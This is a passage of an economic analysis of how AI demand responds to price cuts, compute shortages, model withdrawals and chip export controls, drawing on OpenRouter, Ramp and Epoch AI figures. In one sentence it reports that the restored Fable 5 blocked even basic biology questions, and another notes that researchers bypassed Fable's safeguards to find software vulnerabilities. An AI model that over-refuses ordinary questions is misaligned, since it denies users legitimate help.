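| 27 to 29 July | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July to 14 August | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| From 15 August | $2.00 | $0.20 |

Using the prices in force on 16 of the 19 days, the elasticity is about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Luna's 1.1 is very close to the earlier estimates for single products. Counting only the 50 per cent discount, which was not the whole price change, would give about 2.5 for Terra and 3.8 for Luna. The calculation uses the constant elasticity that links the two prices and quantities, because percentages of an average would understate the response to changes this large.

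Even the corrected figures include usage that switched from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI.

That conclusion is about shares, and a share can fall without anybody switching. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 tokens before the discount, of which competitors supplied 92.9 and Terra and Luna 0.7. If Terra and Luna grew to 8.4 tokens and nobody used less of anything else, the total would be 107.7 and competitors' share would drop to about 86 per cent. Their actual share during the discount was slightly higher, at 87.6 per cent. OpenRouter reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly, although use of Anthropic's did not. Some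 of that use might have grown faster without the discount, so some switching may still have taken place, but its extent can't be calculated from the shares.

Customers could also have switched to OpenRouter from another seller of Terra and Luna. The extra discount was available through OpenRouter, so a business that normally bought from OpenAI directly had a reason to send its requests there for three weeks. Those tokens would count as growth on OpenRouter even if the business used no more AI than before.

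The discount might also indicate whether a temporary price change has a lasting effect on demand, a question that also arises when a temporary removal makes AI more expensive. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount, about 32 per cent used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18 per cent used at least as much per day as before. But Luna's price was still 80 per cent below its launch price after the discount ended, and Terra's was 20 per cent below, so customers who stayed may have been responding to the new list prices. OpenRouter also does not report what share of an undiscounted model's users return within six days, so it is hard to say whether 32 per cent is high.

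Daily use of Terra and Luna was 38 per cent higher after the discount than during it, even though both prices had just doubled. In a thread about the results, OpenRouter attributes this mainly to "a few whales", meaning a handful of very large customers. Total use can therefore rise while most customers cut back or leave. Six days of use driven by a few accounts is weak evidence of the habits of the other 100,000 accounts.

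### The compute shortage of 2026

Price cuts are an imperfect guide to what happens when AI becomes scarce. The 2026 shortage is closer to taking compute out of circulation, although nobody removed any chips. Supply kept growing, but more slowly than buyers wanted.

The rent for an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had assumed that the H100 would become much cheaper to rent, because Nvidia was bringing out a more efficient generation of chips, called Blackwell, in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bases its figures on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It has a commercial interest in the market, since it also helps AI developers find chips to rent and sells data on rents, but it checks the survey against actual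 transactions.

By March, chips for rent without a long contract had sold out across all types. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Providers of on-demand chips usually hold prices steady for long periods and let customers take what is available, so much of the shortage led to refused requests rather than higher prices.

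Demand was growing, partly because software agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, use far more tokens than a person asking questions. SemiAnalysis also points to image and video generators, open-weight models, and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. On the supply side, memory chips cost several times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

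If rents and compute use both rose, that is strong evidence that demand grew. If only supply had changed, use would have fallen as rents rose. But the same figures are little help in estimating the elasticity. Suppose compute use grew by 30 per cent while its price rose by 38 per cent. At the old price, buyers would have wanted 43 per cent more compute than before if the elasticity is 0.3, or 85 per cent more if it is 1.1. Choosing between these elasticities requires a separate measure of how much demand grew.

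SemiAnalysis calls demand relatively inelastic for now. It argues that AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. This is plausible for the firm's own staff, who use billions of tokens a week at around $5 per million. It is less reliable for the least valuable uses, which customers drop first when prices rise.

The rise in one-year rents also overstates the increase that most users faced. The largest AI developers rent most of their chips on four- or five-year contracts, at prices agreed earlier. Higher one-year rents affect them only when they need extra chips or renew a contract.

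A market can also sell out without every chip doing useful work. SemiAnalysis reports that customers who had secured on-demand chips would not give them up, that AI developers renewed contracts on older chips, and that some renters divided up their clusters and sublet parts of them. A customer who sublets chips evidently doesn't need all of them at the time, so some of the demand in early 2026 was for protection against future shortages. If chips became plentiful, those customers could give some up without using less AI.

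### Cheaper tokens and company budgets

OpenAI cut prices on 30 July, in the middle of the chip shortage. It attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, saying that changes to the software that runs on its chips had reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 per cent, and that separate experiments had raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent. Subscribers' fees and allowances stayed the same, but work done with Luna and Terra used up less of the allowance, so subscribers could do more with those models for the same fee.

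Competition, as well as efficiency, put pressure on prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that developers usually wait months before cutting a new model's price, while OpenAI waited three weeks, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. But switching to a cheaper model eases the shortage only if that model needs less compute for the same job. SemiAnalysis lists the popularity of open-weight models among the reasons chips were so hard to find.

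Cheaper tokens may also make new uses worth paying for. In OpenAI's sales announcement, Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, says Luna was making possible uses that Replit had not expected to build for a long time. This is a customer's endorsement, but if many businesses also built new uses, the price cuts would have increased demand for chips during a shortage.

Some companies limit their own spending. According to *AI Token Economics*, an article on Northwood Systems' company blog, Uber spent its entire AI budget for the year in four months. Its managers had encouraged staff to use AI heavily and celebrated those who did on internal leaderboards. From June 2026, Uber capped spending on each AI coding tool at $1,500 per employee per month.

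Such a cap is different from a shortage, because Uber could have bought more tokens at the going price and chose not to. The extra use that its engineers might have liked is therefore not unmet demand, as the term is used here. The cap does affect how employees respond to prices. At $5 per million tokens, $1,500 buys 300 million tokens a month, and at $2.50 it buys 600 million. An employee who always spends up to the limit therefore has an elasticity of exactly 1. Employees who spend less than the limit can respond to a price change however they like.

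If many companies capped their AI spending, a price increase caused by removing compute or models would reduce their use in proportion and leave their spending unchanged. Demand would then be more elastic than Lisk's figure of 0.1 suggests. But the article attributes Uber's overspending to heavy use of agents and per-token billing, not to scarce chips, so Uber's cap is not evidence that the shortage itself made the company want less AI.

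### Prices and capacity in late 2026

H100 rents stopped climbing in late spring. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that an H100 index from the company Ornn peaked on 25 May, then fell by 3 to 9 per cent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two measures for mid-October, an index of actual transactions and the median of 36 advertised prices. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), which the chip-rental company Akash updated in November, cites another median for chips rented on demand.

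| Date | What the figure measures | H100 rent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| 25 May 2026 | Ornn index | $2.94 | LeoDex |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised prices | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | On-demand median | $3.39 | Narahari |

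These figures don't form a single series. Advertised prices run well above what customers pay, and on-demand offers range from about $2 to $12 depending on the provider and the terms. The difference between the two measures for mid-October is larger than the decline since May. Rents were probably no longer rising as they had in the spring, but the size of their fall is less certain.

*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) described the three largest cloud companies as still short of capacity at the end of October. According to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using new capacity almost as fast as it arrived. The same article reports that outside developers and businesses were using almost 32 billion tokens a minute from Google's own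 models, 40 per cent more than a quarter earlier and over four times as many as a year earlier.

When more capacity arrived, buyers took it up at once, so months of scarcity had evidently not made them content with less. This is the closest the shortage comes to testing how demand responds when supply returns. The test is incomplete, because some businesses may have shelved AI projects in the spring and never resumed them, and in a market growing this fast their absence would not show up in the totals.

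Orders for future capacity also suggest strong demand, but less directly. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) puts the combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at nearly $1.7 trillion. Some of these orders may be insurance against scarcity, like the chips that renters refused to release. The same article describes investors' doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify companies' spending on it. If it doesn't, AI developers and other buyers may order fewer chips once their current contracts end, whatever happens to supply.

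Token prices were by then moving in both directions. The software developer Simon Willison lists GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens, half of what GPT-5.6 Luna cost after its July cut. Google is due to double the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December. An increase of that size is rare. Taking compute or models out of circulation would also raise prices, so how Gemini's customers respond should be more informative than how buyers respond to another discount. But the increase is one company's, and customers who leave will have plenty of other models to choose from.

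## What happened when models were withdrawn from users

When a company or government withdraws a model, users can't keep it by paying more, as they could after a price rise. They have to go without, wait or use something else. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best case for studying which they choose, because it was sudden and affected every user, and several companies publish figures on AI use or spending that cover the weeks around it. Planned retirements, a national ban and regional blocks add evidence on what users do when they lose access in other ways.

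### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce prohibited the company from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

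The models came back in stages. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to it, and that on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

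Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built much around it. Most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before, including Anthropic's other models. The case is therefore better evidence of how people replace a new model than of how they cope without one they depend on.

The capability that worried the government may have stayed available throughout Fable's withdrawal. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for Fable's return. If the result is right, leakage for that use was close to 100 per cent from the first day.

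### Where the use went

The most detailed figures come from *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post that tracks how many input tokens OpenRouter's customers sent to each developer's models. Its author concludes that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The first GLM column below gives the post's weekly figures, and the second gives weekly figures recalculated from its daily ones.

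| Week in June 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share, weekly figures | GLM's share, daily figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% |

Total use on OpenRouter rose by a third over the month. Use of Anthropic's models fell slightly after Fable's launch week, but at the end of June it was still more than a fifth higher than before the launch. So the withdrawal slowed Anthropic's growth on OpenRouter without visibly reducing total AI use there.

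GLM's starting share of zero is a mistake. In the post's daily figures, an older version, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8 per cent of all traffic. The weekly figures seem to omit it, since daily use of the new version, GLM-5.2, accounts for almost all of the weekly share. Counting both versions, GLM gained between five and six percentage points over the month.

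The timing also makes it doubtful that the ban caused this gain. In the three days after Anthropic switched Fable off, GLM handled 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, less than usual, though two of those days were a weekend. Its traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and to 600 billion the day after. The launch of a good, cheap model could explain such a rise by itself. A RAND study of website traffic in 135 countries, cited by Chen and Soni in Reuters on 2 July, found that Chinese models' share rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when nobody had withdrawn an American rival.

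Other developers lost share too, although their models remained available. MiniMax, another Chinese company, lost 4.3 percentage points between Fable's launch week and the last week of June, compared with 3.1 for Anthropic. GLM-5.2 probably attracted many customers from other inexpensive models.

If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of 20.7 per cent, it would have handled 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June instead of 5.6 trillion. Even if that whole missing trillion went to GLM, switching from Anthropic would explain only about half of GLM's growth of 1.9 trillion. The true figure is probably lower, since launch-week curiosity would have faded anyway and some customers must have chosen other models. Token counts can also exaggerate how much work moved. In one comparison in the post, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens for a task that takes GPT-5.5 16,000, so a job that moves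 from GPT-5.5 to GLM looks more than twice as large.

OpenRouter is also unlike the rest of the market. Before Fable came out, models from four Chinese developers already handled about two thirds of its traffic. In the same month, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8 per cent of businesses that bought AI used the platforms where companies usually get open-weight and Chinese models. The first figure counts tokens and the second counts businesses, but such a large gap suggests that most companies were not choosing models the way OpenRouter's customers do. OpenRouter's customers had also begun moving to Chinese models long before the ban. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Chinese open-source developers' share of use at about 2 per cent in mid-2025 and more than 50 per cent a year later.

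Even so, the ban may have made developers more willing to try GLM. Some experts told Chen and Soni that the restrictions on Anthropic and the delayed release of GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM. But GLM-5.2 also cost roughly a sixth as much as closed American frontier models, so it would have been attractive anyway. Large companies were slower to switch because changing their AI systems typically takes several months and many worry about the security of Chinese models. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send some work to GLM and keep their American suppliers for the rest.

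### What businesses spent

Ramp, a payments company, tracks AI purchases by tens of thousands of American businesses. In June, 42.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic, up 1.4 percentage points from May, while OpenAI's share was almost unchanged at 39.5 per cent. Anthropic's share rose to 43.5 per cent in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8 per cent in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Businesses did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, but Ramp counts a business as a customer however little it buys, so these figures can't show whether existing customers bought less.

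Spending seems to have suffered for a few weeks. In the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Hammond (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's order, and then recovered. Slash, another payments company, found the same pattern in its customers' card transactions. Its report *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* shows Anthropic regaining the lead from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June.

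Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Hammond gives no figure for June, so the size of the dip is unknown. Revenue grew by about 38 per cent a month from January to May and about 18 per cent a month from May to July. But the average monthly increase in dollars rose from $7.5 billion to about $9 billion, and a company's percentage growth usually slows as it gets bigger, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole slowdown to three weeks without one model.

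Revenue can also fall by more than usage does. Fable cost more than Opus 4.8, so a customer who went back to Opus for the same work paid Anthropic less while using just as much AI.

### Demand for Fable after it returned

Fable sold slowly after it returned, but the withdrawal was probably not the main reason. Hammond reports that in Ramp's data from 70,000 companies, Fable made up only about 11 per cent of businesses' spending on Anthropic's tools by late August, and that customers had adopted it more slowly than earlier frontier models. Fable was third in a July ranking that Willison reproduces, behind Opus 4.8 at 28.0 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3 per cent. If the ranking is by spending, Fable's share was below 8.3 per cent that month, so it was probably still growing.

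Price is the most likely reason for the slow start. Fable cost $50 per million output tokens before and after the ban, and older models could do most of what businesses needed. Analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty mattered less to customers than price and performance. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says that government rules on keeping customer data also discouraged customers from using Fable. That would be an indirect effect of the government's intervention that continued after the model came back.

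The restored product also differed somewhat from the original. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained the model now blocked even basic questions about biology. Because Anthropic was short of computing power, it let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable and planned to charge separately for it after 7 July, a date it postponed twice. Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because nobody knew how long Fable would stay in the subscription. That uncertainty came from Anthropic's decisions about scarce capacity, not from the government.

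Competition had also increased. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 20 July Anthropic made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that change mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July Anthropic launched Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable and soon overtook it in business spending. Because so much changed in one month, Fable's sales can't be used to isolate the effect of its three-week absence.

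The ban brought Fable a lot of attention. Anthropic's statement about it received 13.3 million views on X, and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the announcement of the ban attracted more interest than Fable's launch had. But when Fable returned, the notice attracted only 12 comments on Hacker News and sales started slowly, which suggests that potential customers did not take the earlier attention as a signal of value. For most businesses, curiosity about a banned model was apparently not enough to justify its price.

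### Second suppliers and domestic AI

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the order left businesses and public bodies in allied countries without access, with no warning and usually no contractual right to compensation. Some companies had built the models into their operations, and their work stopped mid-task. Switching to another cloud provider didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic and therefore to every platform that sold its models.

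France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Gordon also reports that Japan was considering OpenAI as a supplier for its cyber defences. That would protect Japan if a problem affected only Anthropic, but OpenAI is subject to the same US law.

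Countries that want *sovereign AI*, meaning systems under their own control, can train frontier models or run open-weight models on domestic computers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider training frontier models unrealistic for almost every country except the United States and China. Running open-weight models is much cheaper, and they estimate that a small country could do it for government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Either choice creates demand for chips. If a country builds this capacity as a reserve and keeps buying American models, its demand for compute rises even though it uses no more AI.

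Most of the large national programmes began before the order, so their cost does not measure its effect. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had reportedly been investing heavily in AI since early 2024. Such programmes also do not make countries fully independent. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, and most run on imported chips.

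Satellite navigation is an older example of the same response. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. The possibility of losing access led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, which they might otherwise not have needed, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar with AI, but by August 2026 it was too early to tell how much new capacity the June order would produce.

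### What software developers do when a model retires

Few open-source projects seem to add a second supplier after a model is withdrawn, though companies often say they will. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) matched 5,139 changes in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, with official retirement notices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these changes, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down. Many changes mentioned a retired model without moving away from it, so two people checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim used their judgements to correct the estimates.

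About 82 per cent of the real moves came after the shutdown date, and half of all the changes came more than 39 days after it. Some of this delay was harmless, because not every application was in active use. The checkers classed 40 per cent of the late moves as repairs to a live service. Most of the rest were planned changes with no mention of a breakdown.

Of the changes that named a new model, about 70 per cent stayed with the company that had retired the old one, 16 per cent added a second company alongside it, and only 8 per cent switched to another company. Developers whose applications had failed were no more likely to switch than others. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 per cent of the moves came late both at the first retirement and at later ones, although the later repairs were quicker. This is weak support for the idea that losing one model makes people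 prepare for the next loss.

The amount of notice seems to matter more. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89 per cent of the moves away from its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only about one move in seven came late. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged developers to plan ahead. But the comparison suggests that longer notice can prevent much of the temporary loss of use when a company retires a model.

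The study omits applications whose owners never replaced the retired model, so it can't measure how much use disappeared permanently. It also concerns open-source software, and large companies may take more precautions. But many commercial applications also depend on a single model. In the latest month of OpenRouter data used in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models.

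Switching models in a simple application may require only a new model name and a few changed lines of code, but Kim found that applications built on a specially trained model needed a median of almost 700 new lines. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), companies that switch suppliers also have to replace access permissions, connections to other software, collections of prompts and internal tests. The effort of switching helps explain why most developers accept their existing supplier's successor model.

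### GPT-4o and users who wanted one particular model

Some users do not regard a model's successor as a substitute. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests, then announced a second removal on 29 January 2026 and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them into categories Wu had defined. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with the model and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026)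 analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 27 per cent and of practical dependence, such as reliance on the model for work, in 13 per cent.

These users were asking for a particular conversational partner, which a more capable model did not necessarily give them. Nobody else could offer them GPT-4o, because OpenAI had never published its weights.

But people who post under a protest hashtag are not a representative sample of users. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure is also an imperfect measure of demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Still, it suggests that most users had already moved to newer models while a small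 group strongly preferred the old one.

Neither study followed what the protesters did next. Posts became less frequent in the weeks after the retirement, but people can stop protesting and still want the product. To find out whether retiring GPT-4o lowered demand for AI, researchers would need to know how many of its users stopped using chatbots altogether.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information and controls. For about four weeks, people in Italy had no official access to ChatGPT, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it.

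Two economists compared the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. If Italian programmers had depended heavily on ChatGPT, their output should have fallen compared with the others'. The economists found no systematic effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. This may be because beginners have more trouble noticing ChatGPT's mistakes and can lose time correcting them.

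In an earlier analysis of about 8,000 users, the same economists found that Italian output halved for two working days and then recovered, and that interest grew in tools that bypass internet restrictions. Some Italians therefore probably kept using ChatGPT throughout the ban, and others could use different coding assistants.

The study measured code, not use of ChatGPT, so it can't show which programmers got around the ban, found a substitute or managed without AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and few companies had built their work around it, so the same ban in 2026 would probably be more disruptive.

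### Countries, distributors and downloaded copies

Some blocks have no planned end. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, but customers there can use Chinese models instead. Gordon estimates that DeepSeek's V4 was about as capable as American models released two to three months earlier, while DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. The blocks leave a large home market to Chinese developers, which now also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic abroad. The Chinese government's restrictions on foreign internet services also help explain why these developers have so many customers at home.

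A developer can also cut off one distributor while still selling to everyone else. In August 2026, after SpaceX agreed to buy the owner of Cursor, a popular coding tool, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models and proposed 12 November as the date. The plan doesn't show how users would respond, but they have an unusually easy choice. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* notes that Cursor lets users select models from many companies and has developed its own. Users can therefore stay with Cursor and switch models, or use OpenAI's models in another coding tool.

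In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, an open-weight model, and took it down within about a day because the team had not completed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights posted copies, and hosting companies offered the model to their customers, so the withdrawal had little effect on anyone who still wanted it.

Such copies are useful only to people who have them before the original disappears. In July 2026, amid reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to the government to oppose this. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies of open models, and enough computing power to run them, instead of relying on a download site. Countries that did so would be hoarding models and computing power in case of a restriction that may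 never come.

### Use lost, moved and resumed

The table sorts the cases by what happened to the use each withdrawal interrupted. "Unknown" means the studies and figures above do not measure it.

| Case | Use lost | Use moved elsewhere | Use resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Some work stopped without warning | Probably to older Claude models and to rivals, including GLM-5.2 | Yes, with tighter safeguards and usage limits |
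| Retired models in open-source software | Some services failed for weeks; permanent losses unknown | Mostly to a newer model from the same company | No, the old models stayed off |
| GPT-4o | A style of conversation that some users valued | Mostly to newer models in ChatGPT | After the first removal only |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Little visible effect on programmers' total output | Unknown | Yes, after about four weeks |
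| OpenAI and Anthropic in China | Unknown | To Chinese models | No |
| WizardLM-2 | Little | To copies of the same model | Not needed |

In all these cases people could still get other AI models, so switching to one was usually the easiest response. Use was more likely to fall when customers had no warning or no close substitute. Either condition can reduce use for a while without reducing demand.

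None of the cases can rule out a lasting fall in demand. Fable and ChatGPT in Italy came back in less than five weeks, too soon for people to lose a habit or for companies to reorganise their work. The longer absences were permanent, so nobody could observe how much people would use if supply returned. A proper test would need a long interruption that affected most suppliers at once, followed by the return of similar products at the old price.

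## What happened when chips and data centres were withheld

The US export controls on AI chips for China have lasted four years, far longer than any temporary withdrawal of a model, and the US government has relaxed them twice. They therefore offer evidence of what a long shortage does and how buyers respond when some supply returns. But companies elsewhere can use the chips that China doesn't get, so use may fall in China without falling worldwide.

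### Four years of controls on chips for China

The dates in the table come mainly from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Date | What changed for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and extends them to more chips |
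| 2024 | Nvidia introduces the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | A new rule allows H200 exports case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff and a cap of half the volume sold to US customers |
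| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200, and the United States restricts remote use of chips abroad |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but no Chinese chip yet matches it. Allowing it was a large relaxation on paper. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

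Few of the H200s reached mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. The Chinese government had withheld approval because it did not want to depend more on American technology, though it had let several large internet companies import about 10,000 each. According to an earlier report that CNA cites, officials wanted companies to use these chips for training and to run their models on Chinese processors. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

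Since mid-2025, the US and Chinese governments have both been keeping American chips out of China, so US policy is not the only cause of the 2026 shortage there.

### Signs that demand persisted

When the H200 partly returned to the market, Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth in one quarter, despite the tariff. This is close to a test of whether buyers would take as much as before if supply came back. The Chinese government limited the purchases, so demand was at least as high as sales.

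Chinese companies also bought weaker chips in large quantities. Before the H20 needed a licence, China imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI counts as 220,000 *H100-equivalents*, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. On that measure, buyers paid about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100, while the H100s in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists had a list price of about $25,000. The H20 was a better purchase than this comparison suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that H100-equivalents leave out memory and software, and that the H20's memory makes it better at running models than its arithmetic suggests. Even so, the companies evidently preferred a poor substitute to going without. In 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of another permitted product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics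 card, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

#### Diverted chips

Some buyers obtained chips that the controls prohibit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Later estimates are much higher.

| Year | Earlier estimate (chips) | Epoch AI's estimate (chips) |
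|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands (CNAS) | None |
| 2024 | About 140,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips could have been smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI made two estimates of the total through 2025. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China and assumed that such cases represent 10 to 80 per cent of the true amount, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each one seems to handle, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

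The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS. The court cases are more independent, but most are still allegations. In the largest, US prosecutors allege that employees of a server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment, and they explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million worth went to China.

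Prices are also evidence of unmet demand. Epoch AI puts the resale price of diverted chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case a seller charged $103 million for chips with a list price of about $50 million, and in another $230 million for chips listed at $180 million. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quoted price, not a completed sale. It also reports that a university's purchasing results that month listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan, although a server includes other parts.

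Chip rents rose worldwide in 2026, so the controls are not the only reason for the increase. A premium shows only that some buyers wanted more chips than they could get at the list price. It is weak evidence of how many others gave up, because the buyers who pay double are the ones who value the chips most.

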